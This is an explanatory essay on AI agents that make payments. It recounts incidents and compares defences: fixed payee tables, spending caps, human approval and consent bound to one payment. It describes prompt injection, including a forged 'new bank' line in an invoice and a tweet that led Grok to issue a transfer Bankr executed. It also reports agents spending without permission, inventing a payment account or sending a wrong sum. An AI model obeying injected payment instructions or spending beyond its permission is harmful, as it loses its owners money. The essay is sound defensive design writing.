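# AI agents and payments: letting the model propose while a fixed script pays

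## How an AI agent makes a payment, and how such payments have gone wrong

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, with tools that turn some of its output into actions. One tool may search the web, another may send email, and a payment tool moves money. Both the conventional payments industry and cryptocurrency firms offer payment tools. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes products that let agents buy things through existing payment networks and bank accounts, and others, such as AgentKit from the exchange Coinbase, that give agents their own cryptocurrency wallets.

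People want AI agents to make payments because an agent that can find a supplier and fill in the order form, but can't pay, leaves its owner to finish the purchase. Yet language models misread figures, sometimes make up account details, and can follow instructions that a stranger has slipped into an email. Such mistakes can be corrected in a draft report, but in a payment they can lose the owner money. One remedy is to let the model only recommend payments and have a payment script make them. The script is an ordinary program that pays only the accounts its owners entered beforehand. Whether this works better than the alternatives depends a good deal on where in a payment the model acts.

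### From request to settlement

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle its bills, and an email arrives with a $1,200 invoice for web hosting. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a reasoning engine, which is typically a language model, and a harness, which is the surrounding program that manages the conversation with the user, keeps temporary information and runs the tools. The harness passes the firm's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the email to the model together.

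To call a tool, the model then generates structured output containing the tool's name followed by its arguments, the values the tool needs to run. A payment needs few arguments. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a study of attacks on wallet agents, prints one agent's prompt, which lists the details of a transaction as the token and amount, the blockchains at either end, the receiving address and the estimated fee. The hosting bill would need only an amount, a currency and an account number.

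A tool call is only text, so no money has moved yet. Hua and colleagues explain that agents typically route their tool calls through one shared point, where software can record each call and the harness may ask the user for approval or apply a permission rule. If nobody has set up such a check, the harness runs the tool.

The tool's software must next show the bank or the network that the payment has the owner's authority. On a blockchain, a ledger copied identically across many computers, the software uses a signing key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature over the details of the transfer. The network's computers accept the transfer if the signature matches the address that holds the funds. They do not check how the transfer came about, so whoever can use the key can pay. At a bank, the software uses a password or an access credential instead, although the bank may add its own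 checks.

Designs differ in who holds the private keys that sign payments. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, as a design in which the model controls the keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. In other designs, a company keeps the keys and signs at the request of the customer's software. This prevents the model from accessing the keys, but it helps little if the company's software signs whatever the model requests.

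The last step is settlement, which is harder to undo on a blockchain than through a bank or card company. Banks and card companies can often reverse a payment, such as one sent to the wrong recipient, and they can halt transfers or freeze accounts along the way. On a blockchain, as Marino and Juels explain, nobody can erase or alter a transaction once a consensus of the network's computers has accepted it, so the owner gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. However, a company that holds customers' keys can step in, as can an exchange where a thief tries to convert tokens into ordinary currency, and the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. Marino and Juels add that users can often avoid these points of control. Safeguards for most blockchain payments therefore have to work before the payment is signed, whereas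 there is usually some chance of correcting a card payment afterwards.

### Four choices in one tool call

Paying the hosting bill involves deciding whether to pay, whom to pay, how much and when. In a traditional accounts office, each answer has a separate source. A manager confirms that the firm received the service, the supplier file holds the account number, the contract gives the price and the invoice gives the due date. In an ordinary agent, a single tool call settles all four. Its arguments specify the payee and the amount, and the harness runs the call as soon as the model outputs it.

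Not every agent has this much freedom. Mao and colleagues grade financial agents from Level 0, where the software only advises and people carry out every action, to Level 3, where people set goals and constraints but don't review individual transactions. They define an autonomous financial agent partly by its ability to act without approval for each transaction. At Level 3, all four choices depend on whatever text is in the model's context.

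That dependence makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material the model reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. The model receives instructions and data as one sequence of words, with no reliable mark to show which words carry authority. Suppose the hosting invoice contains a line stating that the supplier has changed its bank. The line may be true, or a stranger may have written it, and the model can judge only from the wording and its context. The attacker doesn't need a password or signing key, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Mao and colleagues describe the general pattern as a failure that starts in one layer of the system and does its harm in another. A manipulated model produces a transfer, which the wallet signs and the network settles, both working as designed.

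A program can check some of the four choices much more easily than others. Hua and colleagues distinguish objective rules, such as a ban on sending money to one particular account number, from subjective ones, such as a ban on sending money to people the user dislikes. The tool call contains the payee and the amount as values, so software can check the payee against a list and the amount against a limit. Its arguments don't show whether the firm owes the money. An agent can therefore make a well-formed payment that nobody wanted. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a case of unauthorised spending in a research setting.

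### An invented account

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI agent directed customers to the wrong payee. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop, a refrigerator of snacks in the company's San Francisco office, for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop took payments through Venmo, an American payment app, and for a time the model's messages directed customers to a Venmo account that the model had made up. The post does not report whether anybody paid into it.

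Nobody had attacked the shop, and the model had no payment tool. It could search the web, send messages, keep notes and change prices. It sent the false payment destination in an ordinary message, and customers would have sent the money. Checking the agent's outgoing payments would not have caught the error, because the agent wasn't making a payment.

*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that Anthropic added a tool that creates payment links so that the shop could collect money before ordering goods. Such a link presumably also takes the account details from software instead of from the model's text, which would prevent the earlier mistake whenever customers use the link. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface, so that a person had to be consulted before any purchase.

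### A tip of 52 million tokens

Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent, sent the wrong amount. Its developer, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet holding $50,000 and an account on X. In February 2026 a stranger asked the agent for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, then worth roughly $320. The agent sent about 52.4 million units of a token called LOBSTAR. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued them at $441,788 and reported that the recipient sold part of them for about $40,000.

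In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, attributes the mistake to context the agent lost when a session crashed. Onlookers had guessed at a misplaced decimal point or a fault in the interface. Admirers had created the token in the agent's name and given its wallet five percent of the supply. The session then crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. He had the agent read its old conversations, which restored its habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who begged for money, but not the information that the wallet already held a large stock. The agent made its usual purchase of about $300, checked the balance only afterwards, took all 52 million tokens to be the purchase and sent them all.

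This is a developer's account of his own system, and no outside investigator has confirmed it. Still, it fits the numbers better than the decimal theory does. The transfer was roughly 1,400 times the sum requested, while a slipped decimal point multiplies by ten, a hundred or a thousand. Whale Alert also puts the tokens sent at about five percent of the supply, which matches the size of the gift that Pash describes. The transfer didn't involve an injection either, since the stranger asked openly for a small sum and the agent paid the intended recipient.

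It would be hard to catch such a mistake by asking the model to check again. The wallet balance was correct, but the new session did not include where the tokens had come from. Pash mentions checking the balance before and after a transaction as a precaution, and a short program can compare the two without any memory of earlier conversations.

### A public reply that counted as an order

Bankr is a service that trades and transfers cryptocurrency on plain-language commands, including those posted on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts replies from its own X account, so it had a Bankr wallet too.

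On 4 May 2026 a user posted a payment instruction in encoded form. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply addressed to Bankr, and Bankr's software carried it out as though the wallet's owner had given the order. Three billion DRB tokens left the wallet, worth $155,000 to $200,000 according to CryptoSlate and about $200,000 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Some details remain second-hand. The original post had disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it, and the database qualifies most steps of the story with "reportedly".

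Here the failure began with the decision whether to pay, because neither xAI nor anyone else with a claim to the wallet had chosen to make a transfer. The attacker's wording also determined the payee and the amount. The attacker neither obtained nor needed the signing key. The chatbot decoded a message and Bankr executed a command, as both normally do. The fault was in the rule connecting these steps, which treated text from an account as authorized by the account's owner even when a stranger had in effect dictated it.

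Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that 80 percent of the funds had come back and that the token's holders would discuss the rest. That recovery depended on the person who had taken the money cooperating.

Bankr knew of the danger before the theft in May. In 2025, Bankless reported, a user prompted Grok to hand over about 4 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in trading fees from its wallet. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok because, as its developer explained in a quote published by ForkLog, Grok "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet". But Bankr's developers left out this block when they rewrote their agent, as 0xDeployer acknowledged to users after the theft. They have since added a stronger block.

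Another breach followed two weeks later, and press reports have tended to conflate the two. On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets and promised to reimburse the losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) estimates these at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) treats the total as unconfirmed. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed the link between Grok and Bankr once more. But his post, which The Merkle reproduces, takes that explanation from a reply by Bankr's own bot, and a chatbot's account of a breach is weak evidence of its cause. Other signs point to stolen keys. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, found no trace of anyone else logging in to his account. Bankr also advised victims to abandon their wallets and create new ones, with fresh secrets, on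 a clean device, which makes more sense after a leak of keys than after a forged command. This evidence does not justify counting the 14 wallets as a second case of prompt injection.

### Where a check could stand

In the Lobstar Wilde and Grok cases, no effective control checked the generated text before it led to an irreversible transfer. CryptoSlate names three controls that could have changed the outcome when Bankr's software executed the command: a list of permitted recipients, human confirmation and spending limits. These correspond to the main safeguards that designers now offer, and each takes a different decision away from the model.

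The first answer fixes the payee in code. For the hosting bill, the model could propose paying the hosting company. The payment script would then look up the company's account in settings that the model cannot alter, so an account number in the email would not affect where the money went. The second requires a person to approve each payment before the software signs it. In principle, that person can reconsider all four choices, including whether the firm owes the money, which a list of accounts cannot establish. The third lets the agent choose the payee but limits the amount of a payment, the number of payments or the period in which the agent may make them. Within that limit, the agent can still pay either a supplier its owner has never heard of or a thief.

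## The case for a script that pays only fixed destinations

An owner fixes the payee in code by splitting the work between the agent and the payment script. The agent reads the invoice, identifies the supplier and outputs a proposal, a structured recommendation that moves no money by itself. The script, which contains no model, checks the proposal against rules the owner wrote beforehand and pays only if the proposal meets them.

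The argument for this split starts from a pessimistic view of language models. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current language models. Training a model to resist injected instructions, or using a second model to detect them, makes an attack harder without ruling it out. They would instead restrict what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, so that the text can't trigger a harmful action even if it fools the model. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, apply similar reasoning to cryptocurrency trading. They treat the model's output as "untrusted intent", a request from a source that may be mistaken or hostile, and require every order to pass a check before it reaches the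 exchange.

### The proposal and the script

The proposal for the $1,200 hosting bill would have three fields: the payee label `hosting`, the amount, and a short reason such as "June invoice". The label refers to a table row that the firm filled in when it took on the supplier. Each row holds the account to pay, the limits on payments to it, and the memo to include with them. The agent knows the labels but can't read or change the rest of the table.

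```
PAYEES
  label      account   cap      max per 30 days   no repeat within   memo
  hosting    4471      $1,500   2                 20 days            "Customer 2291"
  cleaning   8820      $400     5                 5 days             "Customer 716"
```

handle(proposal), one proposal at a time:
  1  reject unless the fields are exactly payee, amount, reason
  2  reject unless amount is a whole number of cents above zero
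  3  row = PAYEES[payee]; reject if no such row exists
  4  reject if amount > row.cap
  5  reject if this payee, or the account as a whole,
     has used up its number of payments
  6  reject if the log shows the same payee and amount
     within the row's repeat period
  7  write to log: proposal, row, time, "sending"
  8  sign and send(row.account, amount, row.memo)
  9  write to log: the answer from the bank or network
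```

The first two checks remove ambiguity. The script rejects any proposal with an extra field, such as an account number the model has added, because it has no rule for that field. Requiring amounts in whole cents avoids confusion over "1.200", which means twelve hundred in Germany and a little over one in the United States. A model can still misread the $1,200 bill by a factor of a hundred and propose either $120,000, which the cap stops, or $12, which passes and leaves most of the bill unpaid.

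The lookup follows a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on controlling access to data in shared computers, which advises designers to grant access by explicit permission and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a system usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices. For example, a supplier the firm forgot to enter will complain about an unpaid bill. If the firm listed forbidden accounts instead, leaving one out would let a payment to it through, and perhaps nobody would notice.

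The duplicate check catches an agent that handles the same invoice twice, for instance after a crash has wiped its memory of the first time. It won't stop an attacker, who can have the model change the amount by a cent, so the limit on the number of payments has to limit the damage in that case. The script also handles one proposal at a time, since two identical proposals arriving together could otherwise both pass the duplicate check before either entered the log. It logs each payment as "sending" before it sends the money. If the connection drops after the bank has received the order, that entry blocks a second attempt until a person finds out what happened.

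A payment script should reject an excessive amount and tell a person, rather than reduce the amount and pay it. The gate that Borjigin and colleagues describe for trading can allow an order, block it or limit it. In their example, it turns a request to trade with five times the trader's own money into a trade with no borrowing. A smaller trade may still serve the trader's purpose, but a $500 payment does not settle a $1,200 invoice.

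### Labels and addresses

In some designs, the model types the full account number or blockchain address, and the script compares it with a list of approved destinations. If the comparison is exact, this permits the same destinations as a label does. An invented account, like the Venmo account in Anthropic's shop, would be rejected either way. But with a label, the check can go wrong in fewer ways.

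The same destination can be written in several ways. People write bank account numbers with and without spaces, and Ethereum addresses with and without capital letters. A check that accepts all of them needs code to convert between them, and each conversion can introduce a bug. The script may also check one value and pay another. When someone sends a token on Ethereum, the transaction's "to" field usually holds the address of the token's program, and the recipient's address is elsewhere in the data. A check that reads only the "to" field would approve a transfer to anybody. If the model proposes a label instead of an address, the script builds the transaction itself, and the only recipient's address it has is the one in its table.

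The deeper reason for fixed destinations comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, which Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write there.

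The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own license, and no way to show which one it was using for a given file. Hardy doubted that checking names would work, because the billing file was not the only sensitive file in the directory and some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. The rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". His answer was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output.

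A script that signs a payment to whatever address the model types is in the same position as the compiler, because it uses its own authority to act on a name the requester chose. A row in the payee table is closer to a capability, since it identifies an account and records the owner's permission to pay it.

An agent can still put any label in a proposal. Suppose a firm runs one script with one table for two agents, one handling office bills and the other wages. An email could then lead the office agent to propose a payment labeled `bonus_pay`, and the script would make it, even though the owner meant only the wages agent to propose such payments. Giving each agent its own table prevents this.

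### The memo and the fee

A payment memo can determine who gets the money. Some cryptocurrency exchanges receive deposits for many customers at a single address and use a memo or numeric tag to tell them apart. If the firm's payee list includes such an address and the model writes the memo, an attacker with an account at that exchange can collect the payment without changing the address. Ordinary suppliers work in a similar way. The hosting company credits a payment to whichever customer number comes with it, so an injected line in an email could make the firm pay the attacker's hosting bill.

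Free text can also leak information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a hotel description containing an instruction for a booking agent to put the user's data in the comments field. A payment memo can leak data in the same way, and on a public blockchain anyone can read it. The memo may also reach the payee's software, possibly another agent, that follows instructions injected into the text.

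The script should therefore take the memo from the table. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for a medical chatbot, whose summary of a patient's symptoms would follow a fixed structure with no open-ended text, so that it couldn't carry an injection. If a supplier needs an invoice number, the script can accept a few digits from the model and append them to the customer number from the table. The owner would first need to confirm that the supplier credits payments by customer number, because otherwise the attacker could have the payment credited to their own invoice by supplying its number.

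The `reason` field can stay free text as long as the script only stores it. People who read the log should remember that the reason may contain a stranger's words.

For blockchain payments, the script should also calculate the transaction fee itself and refuse to pay more than a set maximum. The fee goes to the network's operators, who are not on the payee list, so a model that sets the fee can send money to outsiders even when the payee is correct.

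### One destination, a table or a list check

The strictest version of the design has a single destination, which the developer hard-codes into the program. A shop could use it to move each day's takings into the owner's savings account. The model would propose only an amount and a reason, so it could get the amount or the timing wrong but not the payee. Changing the destination requires a new version of the program, which is slow, but the change gets the same review as any other code change.

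A firm with thirty suppliers needs a lookup table. The model can then choose the wrong label, so that the cleaning company receives the money for the hosting bill. A separate cap for each supplier prevents some of these mixups. In the table above, the cleaning company can't receive $1,200 because its cap is $400. Clearly different labels also help, since a model is more likely to confuse `hosting` with `hosting_old` than with `cleaning`. Because the table is data, the owner can easily change it without releasing new software, but so can anyone else who gains access to it.

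Checking an address that the model supplies is the weakest of these versions, but it is often the easiest to add. Many wallets and payment tools already take an address as input, so a developer can put a filter in front of them without rebuilding the agent. The filter has to parse every kind of transaction the agent can produce, including every field that could redirect the money. This is manageable for plain transfers but much harder for an agent that trades or lends through other programs on a blockchain, where the money may pass through several addresses before reaching its final destination.

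### Where the rule runs

The protection this rule gives depends on where the script runs. In the simplest arrangement, the script is a function inside the agent's own program. This stops a confused model from paying other destinations if the payment tool is the only tool it has. It protects much less against an agent that can run commands on the computer, because a command could read the signing key from a file, edit the payee table or contact the bank directly.

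Third-party code is also a danger. Borjigin and colleagues describe online marketplaces for "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Security reports in early 2026 documented malicious skills for OpenClaw that collected users' credentials. A skill that runs in the same program as the payment script may be able to read the script's key.

A separate service closes these routes. The script runs under its own user account or on its own machine, together with the key, the table and the log, and the agent can only send it proposals. Saltzer and Schroeder called this arrangement a protected subsystem, a set of procedures and data that other programs can reach only through designated entry points. If the agent has general tools, the owner probably needs at least this separation before relying on the claim that the model can't alter a destination. The agent must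 also have no other way to pay, such as a card saved in its web browser.

The bank or the blockchain can also restrict payments to fixed destinations. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts adaptive agents, which reason under uncertainty, with the deterministic systems at banks and on blockchains, which follow formal rules. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, can hold money and send it only to the addresses on its list. A bank can do the same if it offers a list of approved payees that the agent's credential can't change. A thief who stole the key from the payment service could then pay only the firm's suppliers.

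A bank or smart contract is the strongest place to enforce the destination rule, but not always the other checks. A bank's controls may not include a separate cap for each supplier or a search for duplicates. A smart contract can include both, but its code can be difficult to correct after release. An owner can have the service check amounts and duplicates while the bank or contract refuses unlisted accounts. Somebody can still change the list at the bank or in the contract, so that person's password or key becomes the main target for theft.

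### How much the owner can lose

An attacker who takes complete control of the model's output gets nothing from the payment script if several conditions hold. The script must do what its author intended. No listed destination may belong to the attacker, and this includes any account the attacker holds at a listed exchange. The attacker must have no access to the payee list or the signing key. The script, and not the model, must set the memo and the fee. Even then, the attacker may be able to steal in other ways, such as by having the agent email customers a false account to pay.

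Money can also go to the wrong listed payee, or to the right one too often. The attacker may want only to cause trouble, or the attacker may be a listed supplier who sends an invoice with hidden instructions to pay it twice. Let *B* be the money available in the account, *c* the cap on each payment and *N* the number of payments that the limits allow before somebody notices. Then

misdirected money ≤ min(*B*, *c* × *N*).

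No payment exceeds *c*, there are at most *N* payments in the period, and the account can't pay out more than it holds. The formula assumes that every payment is wrong and as large as the cap permits, so it doesn't depend on how good the model is or how clever the attack is.

Suppose the account holds $20,000, the cap is $500 per payment, the script allows ten payments a day and the owner would notice a problem within two days. The script can make 20 payments in that time, so it can wrongly pay out at most $10,000. If the owner takes four days to notice, the whole $20,000 is at risk. Checking the account every day would reduce the maximum to $5,000, as would halving the cap and still checking every two days.

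The maximum loss depends on how the script counts days. If the count resets at midnight, an attack from noon on Monday to noon on Wednesday spans three calendar days and allows 30 payments, or $15,000. A limit over any 24-hour period keeps the loss to $10,000. The account balance used in the calculation has to include any overdraft and any money that arrives before the owner notices the attack. An account that refills automatically from a larger one effectively has the larger account's balance.

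The caps also have to be high enough to cover the bills. A $500 cap would block the $1,200 hosting invoice, so the owner would have to pay it by hand or give that supplier a higher cap. If the hosting company can receive at most two payments of up to $1,500 each, and the cap for everyone else is $500, the most that could be wrongly paid in two days is 2 × $1,500 + 18 × $500 = $12,000. Some of this money may come back, since suppliers often refund overpayments or credit them to the next bill.

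Borjigin and colleagues derive a related bound for trading. They assume that the loss from a trade grows at no more than a fixed rate *L* as its exposure (its size and borrowing, for example) increases. A gate that keeps exposure below a budget *B* then limits the extra loss from one step to *L* × *B*. For a payment, *L* is 1, because a misdirected dollar loses at most a dollar, but for a trade with borrowed money, *L* depends on the market and nobody knows it in advance. They tested trading limits, not payee lists, on three months of historical prices. The gate cut the largest fall in the account's value from 46 percent to 3 percent, although about 73 percent of the attempts to break its rules still got past it.

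### The action-selector pattern and its cost

Of the six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend, the action-selector pattern is the closest to the payment script. In this pattern, the model translates a request into one or more actions from a predefined list, and the results never return to the model. An action may be a template with blanks for the model to fill in. A payment script offers essentially one template, with blanks for the label, the amount and a reason that goes only into the log.

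Their claim that agents of this kind are immune to prompt injection only partly applies to paying bills. In their example of an assistant that manages files, the model receives the user's request but not the files, so a malicious file can't affect it. An agent that pays invoices has to read them, so an injected line can still influence which label the model picks and how much it proposes. The design therefore needs caps as well as a payee list.

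Another of their patterns, plan-then-execute, narrows the gap by having the model commit to a list of actions before it reads any outside material. If the firm's bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the hosting bill, the agent can choose the label `hosting` before it opens the email, so the invoice can affect only the amount. This works when a person names the supplier, but an agent that watches an inbox and pays whatever falls due has to learn from the emails which suppliers to pay.

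The dual LLM pattern resembles a label design but protects a payment's destination less well. One model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and stores what it finds, such as an email address, in a named variable. A second model uses the variable's name without seeing its content, and ordinary software fills in the value when the action runs. This keeps injected instructions away from the model that has the tools. But the value still comes from the untrusted text, rather than from the owner as in the payee table, so the software could still pay a thief whose account number appeared in an invoice.

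Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the action-selector pattern has drawbacks. For the file assistant, they write that it moves most of the work into designing the commands and mostly gives up the model's ability to search loosely. For a furniture shop's chatbot, they note that the system will wrongly block a harmless request if the developers didn't think of it and it looks unlike anything on the list. A payment script has the same weakness. If a pipe bursts and the only available plumber is not in the table, the agent can't pay the plumber.

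How much an owner loses by limiting payments to a fixed list depends on what they would otherwise let the agent do. Gong argues that financial infrastructure for agents is valuable because it enlarges the set of actions people can safely delegate, not because it gives the agent as much freedom as possible. An owner who would never let a model pay arbitrary accounts loses little and gains an agent that can pay the regular bills. The loss is greater for someone who wanted an agent to find and pay new suppliers.

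### What an auditor can check

People can also inspect the payment script. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple because their flaws don't show up in normal use. A firm might pay correct invoices for years without noticing that its script lacks a check, because nobody has tried to misuse it. Finding such a flaw takes line-by-line reading, which is practical for a few hundred lines of code.

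An auditor can start with the line that sends the money and confirm that no path through the program reaches it without passing every check. The auditor can then print the payee table and call each supplier to confirm the account, using a phone number that didn't come from the invoice. To test the exact limit for the hosting company, the auditor can propose payments of $1,500.00 and then $1,500.01. The auditor can also log in as the agent and try to read the key, and compare a digital fingerprint of the running program with that of the reviewed one.

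None of this has an equivalent for the model. Its files contain billions of numbers, and no line specifies whom it will pay. An auditor can test a model on a thousand invoices, but the results are weak evidence of how it will handle an invoice that an attacker has deliberately worded differently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point to computer vision, where researchers have worked for over a decade on the problem of images altered to fool classifiers and have not solved it. An update from the provider may also change the model, and the auditor would then have to start again.

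Accountants preferred fixed procedures for similar reasons long before language models. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, observed that computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, while businesses care mainly about the integrity of their data. They drew up a policy from commercial practice, in which staff change the accounts only by running procedures certified to keep the books valid. A procedure that takes in unverified data must be able to convert any input into a valid entry or reject it. Procedures must also log enough to reconstruct what they did, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

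The payment script fits this scheme closely, with the model's proposal as the unverified data. The rule about certification suggests that the developer who maintains the agent should not be the only person to approve the script. Because a deterministic script gives the same answer for the same proposal, table and payment history, an auditor can use the log to rerun old proposals and look for decisions that don't match. Borjigin and colleagues design their gate for the same purpose. For each decision, it records the rule that applied, the limits in force and the state of the account.

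The script is deterministic, so a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. An auditor who finds the rule can point to the line, and the developer can fix it and test the fix. But the auditor still can't tell from the log whether the firm owed the money, because the only reason recorded there is one the model wrote after reading an email.

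## The case for human approval of each payment

Someone who works at a firm can often tell whether it owes a payment. The bookkeeper may know that the firm switched web hosts in March, or that a colleague has already paid the June bill by card. A payment script can check only what somebody has recorded for it, and nobody records everything a bookkeeper knows. Requiring human approval lets the bookkeeper use that knowledge before the money is sent.

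### What a person adds

A person can judge what a payment is for. The $1,200 hosting invoice passes all the script's checks if the label is right and the amount is under the cap, even if the firm never rented the server. The bookkeeper can ask the colleague who would have ordered it.

People also notice oddities that no rule covers, such as a bill for a year's maintenance from a company the firm hired last week. Some of the worst agent payments would probably have looked odd to anyone who saw them before they went through. Lobstar Wilde's developer, for example, would have had to approve a gift worth more than $400,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. But the approval request would have needed to show the value in dollars, because 52 million units of an obscure token could easily be worth nothing.

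Human approval also allows a one-off payment to someone who isn't on the payee list, such as a plumber called to fix a burst pipe. The bookkeeper can phone the plumber, confirm the account number and approve that single payment without permanently adding the plumber to the list.

Finally, a person can be held responsible for approving a payment. The owner can ask the bookkeeper why she approved it, and her job may depend on the answer, so she has a reason to check carefully. Many firms also use an arrangement called maker-checker, in which one employee prepares a payment and another approves it, so a thief has to deceive or recruit both. In *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, a proposal for securing payments made by software, the independent inventor Das (2026) calls this arrangement "the correct industrial instinct", although a slow one. Das would let an agent prepare payments but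 recommends against letting it approve the larger ones. An agent checking a payment would read the same invoice as the agent that prepared it, and the same injected instruction might fool both.

Responsibility helps only if the approver has the time and the authority to refuse. An employee who has to clear 300 requests before lunch will take the blame for a bad payment they had little chance of stopping.

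### Which payments to ask about

The simplest policy is to have a person approve every payment. It needs no rule for deciding which payments require approval, so an attacker has no such rule to exploit. A firm with thirty suppliers can probably manage this if its bills can wait over the weekend.

Another policy is to ask for approval only above a threshold, say $500, so the bookkeeper can focus on larger payments. But an attacker who guesses the threshold can have the agent propose ten payments of $499 and move $4,990 without triggering a request. The script therefore also needs to keep a running total of unapproved payments and ask for approval when it reaches, for example, $1,000.

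A firm can also require approval only for the first payment to each payee. This catches most thieves, because a thief's account is usually new to the firm. The script has to identify payees by account number, not name, or it would treat the hosting company with a "new bank" as a known payee. Later payments to the same account go through without approval, including duplicates and wrong amounts. The first approval in effect adds the account to the payee list, so the request should state that the bookkeeper is approving future payments too.

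With batches, the bookkeeper reviews the week's payments together on Friday. Two identical bills on neighboring lines are easier to spot than two identical requests three days apart. But one bad line among forty gets little attention, especially if she checks only the total.

### How an approved payment can change

Suppose the bookkeeper's phone shows the question "Pay $1,200 to the hosting company for invoice 3307?" and she taps yes. The software records her approval of invoice 3307, and the agent then prepares the transfer. It rereads the email to find the account number, comes across the line about the supplier's new bank and enters the attacker's account. The software finds the approval for invoice 3307 and sends the money to the attacker. The bookkeeper made no mistake, but the software had tied her approval only to the invoice number, so the approval still applied after the account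 changed.

Das lists other ways an executed payment can differ from what a person approved. The person can approve 50.00 and the software send 5,000.00 to the same payee. The person can consent to a transfer between two accounts at the same bank, and the software can use that consent to make an instant payment to another bank. One agent can obtain the approval and a different agent use it. The software can also use an approval twice, for instance by retrying after a lost connection or by sending the same payment through a second payment company.

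The approver has to see the account that will receive the money and the exact amount, including the currency. These details should come from the instruction the script is about to send, because an agent's summary ("June hosting, as usual") may repeat an attacker's wording. The agent also must not be able to approve its own payment, as it could if the request appeared in a web browser it can operate.

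### Tying the consent to one payment

Das describes a mechanism for making sure the executed payment matches the approved one. The description is in an Internet-Draft submitted in August 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and not a standard. It expires in February 2027, and under IETF rules it can be cited only as work in progress. Das also notes a related patent application. The draft says the checks should add about 1 to 10 milliseconds to a routine payment, but these figures are targets, not measurements.

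The mechanism works in five steps.

1. Software writes out the details of the payment in a fixed format, including the accounts, amount, currency, payee, payment network and purpose. The format has to settle small matters, such as whether 150 and 150.00 are the same amount.
2. It computes a hash of these details, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes.
3. A protected service checks the payment against the owner's rules and collects any human approvals that the rules require. It then issues a permission that contains the fingerprint, an expiry time and the name of the one component that may use it.
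4. Just before the money moves, that component computes the fingerprint again from the live payment and compares the two.
5. If they match, the component marks the permission as used and makes the payment as a single operation.

In the hosting example, the attacker's account number would produce a different fingerprint and the payment would fail. A payment of $5,000 on an approval for $50 would fail for the same reason. A retry would fail because the software had already used the permission, and a second payment company would refuse the permission because it names only the first company.

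The permission in Das's worked example lasts ten seconds. A longer one could let a payment sit in a queue overnight and go out after somebody had flagged the payee as suspicious. The bookkeeper wouldn't have to answer within ten seconds, since the service issues the permission only after she approves. If nobody answers, no payment goes out, because Das doesn't count a timeout as consent.

These checks protect a payment only if they run in the component that moves the money. Das considers approval ineffective if it exists only on a screen and another program can submit the same payment without it. A firm can't add checks to its bank's systems, but it can put them in a payment script that runs as a separate service.

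A matching fingerprint shows that the software sent the payment on record, but not that the bookkeeper saw the same details. If a false display led her to approve a payment, the fingerprint will still match.

### The European rules on amount and payee

European law covers both the display and the payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how banks and other payment companies must carry out strong customer authentication. Payers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once.

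For online payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking, which the European Commission justifies by the higher risk of fraud in remote payments. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both, so changing either makes it invalid. The bank must also protect what the payer sees on screen from tampering. If the bookkeeper authenticates a payment of €1,200 to the hosting company, nobody can use her code to pay €12,000 or to pay somebody else.

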